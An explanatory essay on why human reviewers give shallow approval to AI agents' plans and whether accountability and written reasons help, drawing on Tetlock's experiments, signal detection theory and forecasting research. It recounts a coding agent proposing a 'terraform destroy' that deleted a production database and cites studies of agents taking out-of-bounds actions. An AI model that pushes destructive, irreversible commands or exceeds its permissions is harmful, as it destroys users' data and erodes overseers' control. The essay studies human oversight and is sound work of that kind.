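# Accountability and Written Justification as Guards Against Shallow Approval of AI Plans

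## Accountability, written reasons and the problem of shallow approval

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Companies and individual users often have the agent present a plan before certain actions so that a person can approve or reject it. Approval should mean that someone examined the plan. Shallow approval is approval given without that examination. One possible guard is to hold reviewers accountable for what they approve and have them write down their reasons.

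A typical case might begin late in the afternoon, when a coding agent asks a software engineer to approve deleting a group of duplicate servers with a single command. It briefly argues that deleting them one at a time is slow and that all of them are left over from the morning's test. The engineer has approved perhaps thirty such requests since breakfast, and none caused trouble. To check this one, she would have to open a configuration file and compare two lists, which would take ten minutes. The argument sounds right, so she approves the request without checking.

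Alexey Grigorev, who founded the online learning community DataTalks.Club, lost a live database in much this way, as he recounts in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview published by the software vendor Rootly. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to remove some cloud resources that it had created needlessly. The agent began deleting them one by one, then suggested `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything listed in its state file. Grigorev thought that made sense. He had not noticed that the agent had unpacked an archive into the working folder, so the state file now described his production system. The command deleted the database and its backups. Amazon, which hosted both, took 24 hours to restore a copy. Fortune (2026) traced the same loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev was running the agent with permission checks off, so he agreed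 in conversation rather than through a formal approval step. But even though he teaches the tool in question and the system was his own, he accepted a plausible argument without checking the state file.

### Why approval becomes shallow

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, which is something people do, such as accepting a wrong output, from trust, which is something they feel. Shallow approval is also a behavior, so a reviewer who distrusts the agent can still approve its plan without examining it properly. But unlike an output that someone overrelies on, the plan may well be good. Since most plans are good, most shallow approvals do no harm, and reviewers are rarely corrected for the habit.

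Some arithmetic shows why a sensible reviewer might give shallow approval. Let *p* be the chance that a plan has a flaw, *q* the chance that a check would find the flaw, *L* the loss the reviewer would personally suffer from letting it through, and *c* the effort of checking. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. With a 10% chance of a flaw, an even chance of finding it and an hour of personal trouble at stake, the left side comes to three minutes, which is less than the ten minutes the engineer's check takes.

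*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes an account of this kind, in which people who rely too much on an AI system have weighed the effort of engaging with the task. On this account, an explanation, including the agent's own argument, should reduce overreliance only where it makes checking easier. The message about leftover servers gives the engineer a reason to agree, but comparing the two lists takes as long as it did before.

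Most plans are sound, which makes *p* small. Rarity also changes how people search. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans, miss rates can climb from about 10% to 30 or 40% when experimenters make targets rarer and change nothing else. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They used signal detection theory, which splits performance into sensitivity (how well someone can tell targets from everything else) and criterion (how much evidence someone wants before saying "target"). Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, shifting the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity.

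That estimate may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, and it may not carry over from pictures to plans. However, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), which is closer to AI, reports the same pattern among people who label data. In one of its studies, 10% of the items contained targets, and individual labellers missed more than half of those targets. Pooling several people's answers did not help, because if each person is more likely than not to miss a target, the majority will usually miss it too. This suggests that adding a second reviewer may not fix shallow approval.

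Time spent checking is also harder to justify when work piles up. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who faces a queue of AI drafts and whose best effort is zero below some level of perceived risk. A fuller queue makes each minute more valuable, which raises that threshold. In one calibration, it rises from about 0.11 to 0.33 as high-risk drafts become more common, so the reviewer passes more doubtful drafts without scrutiny just when more of the drafts are risky. These numbers come from a model, not from observed behaviour, but practitioners told Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, that reading permission requests carefully is exhausting and that they skim. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that frequent, uninformative prompts push users towards allowing everything. Asking a person to approve an action also does not guarantee that they check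 it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which users who had set standing rules for an agent personally approved most of the out-of-bounds actions that it went on to take.

*L* is small if a missed flaw surfaces months later, becomes someone else's problem, or never surfaces. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that passed the automatic checks, although the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8),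 though some of that difference must be repair time.

People were more alert after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it's weak evidence for how fast vigilance fades. It does fit one interviewee's account of checking the system's work at first, then letting it carry on once it seemed to be doing well.

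An organisation can lose far more from a missed flaw than the reviewer does. Accountability can narrow that gap by making the reviewer bear some of the organisation's loss.

### What accountability consists of

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain a judgment to others, with consequences if the explanation is poor. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, stress that no evaluation need ever take place. The person has to believe that an evaluation could happen, that some audience might want an explanation, and that rewards or sanctions depend on it. A company whose policy makes reviewers answerable has very little accountability if every reviewer knows that nobody asks for explanations.

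Accountability usually combines four things that can also occur separately. The engineer is identifiable if the log records her name beside the approval. She is observed if a colleague can see her screen. She has to give reasons if the form has a required field for explaining why the plan is safe, and she faces consequences if a bad answer can affect her pay or her job. An approval system can easily log her name without including any of the other three.

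In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) investigated which part of accountability makes people rate themselves less generously. Students wrote a short essay on whether the United States should explore Mars and then graded it themselves. Some expected to defend their grades to a graduate student in a nearby office, while others believed that their grades were anonymous. On a nine-point scale, the accountable students gave themselves 6.31 on average and the anonymous ones 6.82. Later experiments in the series traced the effect to identifiability, which made people expect an evaluation and dwell on their weaknesses. The difference is only about half a point, and marking down one's own essay differs from finding a flaw in a plan. Still, the result casts some doubt on the assumption that the reasons themselves matter most, since requiring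 a name on the approval might achieve part of the effect alone.

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes a process that starts with an explanation, after which the audience can ask questions and pass judgment before any consequences follow. A text box for written reasons on an approval form covers only the explanation.

People can be held accountable for how they decided or for how things turned out. Under process accountability, the engineer has to show that she compared the two lists, whatever happened next, while under outcome accountability she has to answer for the missing database, however carefully she looked. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) set out the case for each in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. Supporters of process accountability think it unfair and wasteful to punish people for bad luck, while supporters of outcome accountability want to push people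 to find better methods and warn that process rules can become ritual. Laboratory experiments mostly favour process accountability, but Patil and colleagues point out that participants typically did not know which procedures their evaluators approved of. Employees often do know, and can follow those procedures just for show. Under outcome accountability, a careless reviewer of agents' plans can keep a clean record for a long time when flaws are rare and slow to appear.

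It also matters whether the reviewer knows in advance what the people she answers to think. If she knows that her manager wants the release out by Friday, "yes" is the easy answer to defend, and she can give it without examining anything. If she cannot guess their views, she has to come up with the objections herself. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a survey of the field, found that judgment typically improves when the audience's views are unknown, provided that people learn they will be held accountable before they form a judgment. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to defend what they have already done.

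### Three ways a written-reason rule could work

A written-justification requirement is a rule that a decision does not count, or is recorded as unexplained, unless the decision-maker writes down reasons for it. Such a rule could make people think about the decision, make them worry about who will read their reasons, or make one of their options more of a chore to choose. These effects could occur together, but each implies different results.

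Writing a reason may force the engineer to think. To finish the sentence "this command is safe because", she has to look for a reason, and she may find that she doesn't have one. If writing does force thought, the rule should help even if nobody reads the reasons, as long as she writes them herself before deciding. She should catch more flawed plans without rejecting more sound ones. The benefit should disappear if she pastes in a stock phrase or lets software draft the text.

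If reviewers take care because they expect someone to read their reasons, the text matters less than who will see it. They would probably become less careful as they learned that nobody opens the file, and more careful again when a supervisor started asking questions. If they knew the reader's preferences, they would probably write reasons that mostly matched them. If the reader let anything pass, they would probably use stock wording that fits almost any case and so doesn't show whether they examined this one.

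The effort of writing a reason might also just discourage reviewers from whichever decision requires one, whether or not they think any harder. If only approvals need a reason, rejection becomes the easier choice, and reviewers should reject more plans of every kind, including sound ones. A rule that requires reasons only for rejections makes shallow approval even easier. Requiring reasons for both should slow every review and leave the balance between approvals and rejections roughly unchanged.

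If Grigorev had needed to write a reason before agreeing to the destroy command, he would probably have written that the state file listed only the new resources. Writing this might have prompted him to check the file, or it might not have, since he was sure of it. A reader could hardly have made a difference, because he worked alone. If the text box had annoyed him into carrying on one resource at a time, the database might have survived without anyone understanding the danger.

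### One hundred plans

Suppose a reviewer gets 100 plans, 10 of them flawed, and rejects 3 of the flawed plans and 5 of the sound ones. The hit rate, the share of interventions that prove warranted, is 3 of 8. The organisation then introduces a rule requiring written reasons, and the reviewer starts to reject 6 of the flawed plans. The rule's effect depends on how many sound plans she now rejects too.

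| | Before the rule | Mostly more caution | Better judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans rejected (of 10) | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Sound plans rejected (of 90) | 5 | 18 | 5 |
| All rejections | 8 | 24 | 11 |
| Hit rate | 3 of 8 (38%) | 6 of 24 (25%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Flawed plans approved | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Signal detection theory measures this difference with a sensitivity index, *d′*. It is calculated by converting the rates at which the reviewer rejects flawed plans and sound plans into standard-deviation units, then subtracting the second from the first. Before the rule, she rejects 30% of flawed plans and 5.6% of sound ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. If she rejects 60% of flawed plans and 18 sound plans (20%) under the rule, *d′* is still about 1.1, because she rejects plans more readily but is no better at telling them apart. If she rejects 60% of flawed plans but only 5 sound ones,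 *d′* rises to about 1.8.

Extra caution can still be worthwhile. It stops 3 more flawed plans but also 13 more sound ones, so it helps overall if a flawed plan does more than about four times the damage of a wrongful rejection. That would easily be true of a plan that could damage a production database, but not of one whose only flaw is a badly named file.

A manager cannot tell from the number of rejections alone which of these changes took place. If rejections go from 8 to 11, the 11 might include 6 flawed plans, as in the table's example of better judgment. They could also be the original 3 flawed plans and 8 sound ones, in which case the rule has caught no more flawed plans than before. The hit rate helps but isn't enough, because a reviewer who rejects only one plan, and is right about it, scores 100% while letting nine flawed plans through. To fill in the bottom row of the table, the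 manager has to know which of the approved plans were flawed. Dissanayake and colleagues could count their participants' misses because they had planted the defects themselves. An organisation would have to plant some too, or pay someone to recheck a sample of the approved plans.

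## Tetlock's experiments: answering to an audience whose views are known or unknown

A reviewer who expects to explain her approvals can prepare by examining each plan more closely or by working out which answer her audience wants to hear. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a series of experiments to find out when people do each. The participants gave opinions on politics, acted as jurors and guessed how strangers would answer a personality test, and none of the experiments involved AI.

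Tetlock assumes that people are "cognitive misers", who save mental effort where they can and decide quickly using simple rules. Someone who has to justify a judgment will therefore look for the easiest way to satisfy the audience. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) argue that the easiest way depends on whether people know the audience's views and whether they have already taken a position.

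People who know the audience's views and have no position of their own to protect can adopt those views without weighing the issue themselves, a shortcut Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. People who don't know what the audience thinks can't do this, so they have to imagine the objections a critic might raise and deal with them in advance, which he calls pre-emptive self-criticism. People who have already committed themselves to a position would look weak if they changed their minds, so they turn to defensive bolstering, spending most of their effort on reasons why they were right.

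For example, if the engineer with the duplicate servers has to give her reasons only after she clicks "approve", she will probably write whatever supports approval.

Tetlock and colleagues wanted the model to reconcile findings that seemed to conflict. Negotiators who had to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise, presumably because those people wanted them to be tough. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. But in several of Tetlock's studies, people who expected to justify themselves thought more carefully.

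### The experiment on political opinions

Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised one group anonymity. Everyone else expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about their partner, while others learned that the partner was consistently liberal or conservative.

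Half the participants spent five minutes listing their thoughts before they marked their positions on a set of seven-point scales. The other half marked their positions first. All of them knew from the start whether they would have to justify themselves. The partner would see the positions but not the thoughts.

Two coders scored the thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7, though nobody scored 7. The score depends on how many separate considerations someone mentions and how well they connect them, not on which side they take. Someone who condemned the death penalty as barbaric and said nothing more scored 1. Someone who thought that some crimes warrant it, but worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3. To score 5, people had to relate the considerations to each other, for example by explaining why victims and criminals see the matter differently and then saying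 when they would support an execution.

The table gives the average complexity of people's thoughts and their average position, where a higher number means a more liberal one.

| Person to answer to | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Partner with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
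| Liberal partner | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative partner | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who wrote first and knew nothing about their partner had the most complex thoughts, averaging 2.05 against 1.56 for the anonymous group. The difference is statistically reliable but modest. A score of 2 typically means that someone hedged or hinted at another side, and a score of 3 requires at least two distinct considerations, so the average person with an unknown audience still did not set out both sides.

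Some of them might have taken a middle position just to minimise disagreement with anyone. Their average position barely differed from the anonymous group's, although this could also happen if people moved towards the middle from both sides. Taking a middle position would also not by itself explain why their thoughts became more complex.

Accountability had the opposite effect on people who marked their positions before writing their thoughts. The accountable people in this group had simpler thoughts than the anonymous ones, whichever partner they expected. This simplification appeared only when people had both committed themselves and expected to answer to someone, since anonymous people's thoughts were about equally complex whether they marked their positions or wrote first.

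These people knew about the conversation before they took their positions. Telling reviewers in advance that they will have to explain their decisions may therefore achieve little if they still decide at once and write their reasons afterwards.

People who knew their partner's politics shifted towards the partner's views, to 5.49 with a liberal partner and 4.37 with a conservative one, but only if they wrote first. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift to be automatic, so the order should not have mattered. They concluded instead that people used the time to imagine how the partner saw the issue and adopted some of that perspective. The acceptability heuristic therefore required some thought in this experiment.

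That complicates the case for making reviewers write their reasons before deciding. People who wrote first were more self-critical when they didn't know their audience's views, and conformed more when they did. A reviewer who drafts a justification for a manager with obvious preferences might end up closer to those preferences than if she had just clicked a button. But the experiment can't separate the effect of writing from that of having five minutes to think. Also, a manager would read the reviewer's reasons, whereas the partner in the experiment was never going to read what people wrote.

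Most participants leaned liberal, and those who wrote first for a conservative partner listed about as even a mix of liberal and conservative thoughts as people who didn't know their audience's views. A known sceptic may therefore make reviewers consider both sides. But these participants also moved towards their partner's position, so a reader known to dislike risky plans might just make rejection the easy answer.

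### Tests of accuracy and bias

Complex thoughts about the death penalty aren't necessarily better, since there is no agreed answer to compare them with. Some of Tetlock's other experiments come closer to testing the quality of judgment. In one from 1983, students acted as jurors in a murder case. People who read a series of facts often give too much weight to the early ones, which psychologists call the primacy effect. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) recount in *Accountability* that the effect disappeared among students who expected to justify their verdicts, and that these students also remembered the evidence better. An engineer who reads an agent's argument before she opens the configuration file risks giving the argument too much weight in the same way.

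In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) had participants read how a real person had answered 16 items on a personality questionnaire, then predict that person's answers to 16 more. The predictions could be checked against the person's actual answers. Some participants learned before reading anything that they would have to justify their predictions, some learned only after reading the first answers, and some stayed anonymous. Those who knew from the beginning predicted more accurately than either of the other groups, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

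The people who found out late had not yet made any predictions to defend, but they had already read the evidence without expecting to justify their predictions. An approval form that presents the agent's whole case before asking for a justification could have the same weakness, although a reviewer who has filled in the form before will expect the request.

### Which audiences help

Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability improves judgment under several conditions, including advance notice and an audience whose views are unknown. When Beck interviewed Tetlock about these conditions for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, he said that most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects.

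The audience should also be well informed and interested in accuracy. An uninformed reader can't tell a good reason from one that only sounds good, so the writer has little need to find a good one. A manager who knows nothing about state files would accept "only test servers affected" whether or not the engineer had checked. If the reader cares mainly about speed or tidy records, the writer can satisfy her without being right. It may also matter whether the audience asks about the reasoning or the result, and experiments with forecasters have tested this more directly.

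People also need to respect the audience and accept its right to ask for their reasons. Lerner and Tetlock warn that people who think an illegitimate audience is trying to influence them may assert their own views more vigorously or disengage from the task. Engineers might react this way if they suspect their company collects their reasons only to blame them later.

All these conditions are hard to meet in one workplace. The colleagues whose judgment a reviewer respects are often people she knows well, so she can guess what they think. Sedikides and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment where students had to defend the grades they gave their own essays. The students answered to an invented stranger with an impressive list of publications and no power over anyone in the experiment. A company might come closer to meeting the conditions by picking the reader at random from several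 experienced engineers who are known to disagree.

### Irrelevant details and easy defences

Tetlock and Boettger suspected that the extra thinking could also do harm. They asked 160 undergraduates to make predictions, including the grade average of a student called Robert. Some participants knew only that Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also read several facts that at least 80% of people in an earlier test had judged useless for predicting grades, such as how often he played tennis and that he had never dated anyone for more than two months. Irrelevant facts like these tend to pull predictions towards the average, as if they weakened the relevant evidence. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

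Participants who thought they knew nothing useful could predict the college's average of about 3.0. Anonymous participants who knew only Robert's study hours made predictions that were on average 0.58 points from that average, and adding irrelevant facts cut the distance to 0.32. Among participants who expected a taped interview about their judgments, the same facts cut it from 0.62 to 0.11. The irrelevant facts therefore removed 45% of the influence of study hours in the anonymous group and 82% in the accountable group. The results were similar when participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

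When the additional facts were relevant and pointed the same way as the study hours, accountable participants made more extreme predictions than anonymous ones, which suggests they didn't just prefer safe, middling answers. They seem to have taken all the facts seriously, including the useless ones. One of them read Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would presumably hurt his grades, and another took his cheerfulness for superficiality.

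The participants' wish for an answer they could defend would explain this. Someone who expects to be asked "why did you ignore that?" about any fact on the page can prepare by finding a meaning for every fact, even though this makes the prediction worse. The same thing might happen when a long plan from an AI agent contains one alarming line among twenty harmless ones. An accountable reviewer would be more likely to read all twenty-one lines, but she might also let the harmless ones reassure her about the alarming one.

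Some choices are easier to defend than others, whatever their merits. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers list several errors that accountability can make worse. People become more reluctant to take risks, perhaps because they are questioned more about a visible loss than a missed gain. They avoid options with unknown odds, since known odds give them something to cite if they lose. They also stick with projects that have already cost a lot, because stopping would mean admitting the money was wasted.

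Tetlock and Mellers also mention that accountability can make people more susceptible to plausible but wrong reasoning. This is a particular danger with AI agents, which often argue for their requests. If the engineer has to explain why she approved the deletion, she can repeat the agent's argument, so having to give a reason does little to make her check the servers.

### Advertising agencies

What counts as defensible can also differ between people in the same company. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) reports an experiment in which professional staff at several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about 12 advertisements. They first recorded their private opinion of each advertisement, then received market research and predicted how much consumers would like each one. The experiment varied how informative the research was and whether people expected to answer for their predictions.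 A statistical model then estimated how much weight each person gave to the research and to their own opinion.

When they expected to justify themselves, account managers and researchers, whose supervisors favour numbers and analysis, gave the research more weight, while creative staff, whose department prizes empathy and personal judgment, gave it less. Each group moved further towards the way of deciding that its own superiors respected, which the paper calls policy bolstering. Accountability could therefore increase disagreement among colleagues who had to agree.

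Accountability did make people attend to the quality of the research. When the data were uninformative, accountable staff relied more on their own opinions, which is a better response than searching for meaning in them, as the students did with Robert's tennis. But accountability also made staff more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, it had made people slightly less confident.

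In a software company, a security engineer and a product manager might both have to approve an agent's plan. If each answers to their own department, the engineer may look harder for dangers and the manager for reasons to ship. That could be useful if the company wants both perspectives, but it wouldn't necessarily make either person a better judge of whether the plan is safe.

### Replications and later reviews

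*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019) covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. It reports that accountability has many desirable effects on how people decide and behave, but that the findings do not always carry over to public administration. In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, Schillemans (2022) reports that about 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% used students, and that effects are consistently larger for students than for professionals.

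Schillemans adapted Tetlock's juror experiment for professionals. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence, half of them incriminating, about whether the chief executive of a bankrupt organisation was guilty of mismanagement. In the first two rounds, with 86 students and 77 regulators, people judged him more harshly if the incriminating evidence came last. Tetlock had found that early evidence counted for more, but his jurors had two minutes to think before answering and Schillemans's participants had none.

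Accountability made no difference in those two rounds. Schillemans learned afterwards that some participants had missed or disregarded the notice that someone would assess their judgments. He then told some of a new group of 85 judges and other legal professionals that they would have to explain themselves face to face to their peers and professors. These people took longer, remembered more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes than the rest. Schillemans also reports that the order of the evidence no longer swayed them. However, they were no more likely to weigh the arguments against each other in their written reasons. Many participants, accountable or not, just listed points.

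A notice on an approval screen is much more like Schillemans's failed attempt than a meeting with peers. If regulators with only one case to consider overlooked such a notice, a reviewer on her thirtieth request of the day may well overlook it too.

Two other studies also found limited benefits from accountability. *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest – Sometimes* (INFORMS, 2000) describes research by J. Edward Russo and colleagues on auditors and salespeople, who tended to distort new information to support whichever option was already ahead. Accountability reduced this distortion to a limited extent among the salespeople and not at all among the auditors. In a Virginia Tech thesis, *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. The thesis predicted that accountable raters who knew nobody else's opinion would think in more complex ways and rate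 more accurately, as Tetlock's model implies, but they did neither.

These few studies suggest that accountability can make professionals pay closer attention. They give less support to the idea that it makes them consider arguments against their own views. Nearly all the experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn what their audience would accept, whereas someone who approves thirty plans a day could learn that within a week.

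### When the employer wants the plan approved

Tetlock could keep an audience's views secret, but reviewers at work have many clues about what their audience wants. Suppose that the engineer's team has promised a release by Friday, that her manager often praises how much time the agents save, and that the last colleague who had to explain a decision had rejected a plan. Although nobody has told her to approve anything, she can infer that she will have to defend a rejection immediately, but an approval only if something goes wrong.

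In a similar experiment in the Virginia Tech thesis, half the raters learned that a supervisor had already given the interviewer a poor rating. Those who knew this and expected to account for their own ratings were harsher than the other raters, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate. Accountability had made the supervisor's opinion more influential. Surprisingly, raters who expected both feedback on their justifications and a reward for accuracy did not process the information less thoroughly after hearing the supervisor's view. An employer who wants honest reviews might therefore have to reward correct rejections visibly, as well as ask for reasons.

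It also matters whether the engineer knows she has given in. Tetlock told Beck that some people move towards an audience's views and return to their own as soon as the audience has gone, while others shift without noticing. A reviewer who approved a plan against her own judgment could still voice her doubts in a confidential survey, but one who had come to share her manager's optimism would have none to report.

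Tetlock and Mellers describe forecasters who are equally good at recognising countries that are building nuclear weapons but need different amounts of evidence before they say so, because they differ on which errors their task allows. An employer's enthusiasm could similarly lead reviewers to want more evidence before they reject a plan. The reviewer with 100 plans rejected 3 of the 10 flawed ones and 5 of the 90 sound ones. If she becomes more reluctant to reject plans but no worse at telling them apart, she might reject 1 flawed plan and 1 sound one. Her manager would see fewer delays and a rise from 38% to 50% in the share of her rejections that were correct, but nine of the ten flawed plans would go ahead.

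## Forecasters held to account for their reasoning or for their results

In most laboratory experiments, process accountability, where people answer for how they decided, works better than outcome accountability, where they answer for the result. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, however, people who answered for their results ended up more accurate.

### The laboratory case for process accountability

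Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) made one of the early comparisons. Participants estimated how likely it was that other people held certain attitudes. Some expected an interview about how they had reached their estimates, while others could earn a bonus for accuracy. Those who expected the interview gave more accurate probabilities. They were also better calibrated, meaning the things they called 70% likely came closer to being true 70% of the time. It isn't clear what they did differently, since both groups looked up about the same information.

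Simonson and Staw (1992) studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in something failing. In such experiments, participants choose an investment, learn that it is doing badly and then decide how much more money to give it. Those who had to answer for how they made the decision put less into the failing option than those who had to answer for the result. Simonson and Staw thought that process accountability had made people more vigilant. But Moser, Wolff and Soucek point out in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique* that Simonson and Staw did not measure anyone's thinking. The participants might simply have wanted to get out of an unpleasant situation.

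The result has not replicated well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as a failure. They first kept as close as they could to the original materials, then tried again with more participants and stronger accountability, and found no effect either time. The underlying tendency to escalate has replicated a little better. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's 1976 experiment, which linked escalation to personal responsibility.

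Moser and colleagues studied how the effect develops over time. Their participants played managers who received mostly bad news about a trainee over eight stages and could keep, dismiss or transfer him at each stage. Process accountability did more to make people give up on the trainee in the later stages than in the early ones. Moser and colleagues argue that people who must defend their process want to gather evidence first, and that the time they spend doing so commits them further. This is tentative because the analysis included only 76 students. But a reviewer who doubts an agent's plan might similarly let it run for a few more steps to see what happens, which is risky if one of those steps could delete something.

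### Why pressure for results might narrow thinking

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that outcome accountability is stressful because people can't fully control results. On this view, too much stress makes thinking rigid, whereas people accountable for their process can feel safe as long as they use a method they can defend. They also thought that outcome accountability offers no guidance, and compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. It may also encourage people to continue a failing investment, because stopping makes the loss final while continuing leaves some chance of a good result to report.

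In *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation on accountability, Sluga doubts the first two explanations. The only study Sluga knew of that measured stress found similar levels under both kinds of accountability. Guidance is also an unlikely cause, because most experiments tell people that they will have to explain their process but not what a good process is. The best-supported explanation is that process accountability makes people think more slowly and deliberately, although some of the evidence is mixed.

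The experiments may also have been comparing something else. Patil and colleagues point out that participants under process accountability usually expected an interview, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their views. Participants under outcome accountability often just got money for good answers. If people's judgment improved because they felt respected, a company that demands written reasons in an accusing tone shouldn't expect the same benefit.

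### A ten-month forecasting tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared accountability for reasoning with accountability for results in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people, nearly all of them graduates, could forecast up to 137 events. One question was whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Participants gave a probability, could write a justification, and could change their forecast until the question closed. About a third worked alone and the rest worked in teams.

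Everyone first took a 90-minute online course in forecasting. It taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened before, to revise forecasts as time passed and to review their past mistakes. Chang and colleagues then divided the participants at random into three groups:

- The outcome group had to be as accurate as possible by any method. Its members received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions was settled, about three times a month.
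- The process group had to forecast in the right way, and the organisers promised that bad luck on a question would not lower anyone's score. Its members received a process score each month. They could see how their questions turned out, but they got no accuracy scores until the tournament was over.
- The hybrid group answered for both, with each counting for half. This is hybrid accountability.

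### How the Brier score works

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance of a missile test, and so a 25% chance of no test. If the test takes place, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125. Lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

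Forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If the chance of a test is 75%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.375 (three-quarters of 0.125 plus a quarter of 1.125). A forecaster who exaggerates to 100% would score 0 three-quarters of the time and 2 otherwise, for a worse average of 0.5.

### How the organisers graded written reasons

Half of the process score came from the forecasters' behaviour. Chang and colleagues searched the previous three years of the tournament for habits that correlated with accuracy. They chose four for people working alone: how many forecasts someone made per question, how many links they put in their justifications, how often they opened news stories on the site, and how many of their comments they marked as especially useful. Forecasters knew roughly how this part of the score worked, but not which habits counted.

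The other half came from readers. Forecasters from another part of the tournament, who had taken the same course and were not competing with the writers, rated each justification from 1 to 5 based on how useful it was for their own forecasts and how insightfully it applied the training. They could not see who had written it or what probability the writer had given. Each justification had about eleven raters on average, and Chang and colleagues corrected for raters who were unusually harsh or lenient.

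Few companies would put this much work into reading the reasons on an approval form. Even in this study, some participants submitted boilerplate. Chang and colleagues discarded comments that contained only text from a pull-down menu, and found that one forecaster had written about 60% of the discarded comments.

### Results for accuracy and for readers

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. They also counted how often raters changed their own forecasts after reading a justification.

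| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led to a changed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Results and process | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate and the process group the least. The difference was fairly small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and was less certain for individual forecasters than for the averages. Individuals in these two groups did about equally well on the tournament's early questions. The outcome group moved ahead on later questions, which suggests that its members were learning from their scores. Individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group throughout.

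A separate group of forecasters who were not held accountable did much worse, scoring 0.411 against the outcome group's 0.282 in that comparison. That gap probably overstates the benefit of accountability. The unaccountable forecasters had joined through media coverage and faced fewer entry requirements. They also had no training, though this may not matter much, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for their results did as well as trained ones. More importantly, they received no feedback, so they had little chance to learn from their errors.

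Differences in feedback also complicate the comparison between process and outcome accountability. The outcome group got frequent scores on what Chang and colleagues were measuring, while the process group got a monthly score on something else. People in the process group were also more likely to drop out. Among those working alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group, so the later comparisons involve slightly different kinds of people.

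The process group's poor performance is still surprising, because the guidelines seemed to work. In all three groups, people who reported using them more often were more accurate. Chang and colleagues suspect that process accountability made people monitor their own thinking too closely and experiment too little. A habit may also become a worse sign of good thinking once people are rewarded for it. For example, a forecaster may include many links because they are curious and read widely, but someone who wants to look thorough can add links without learning much from them.

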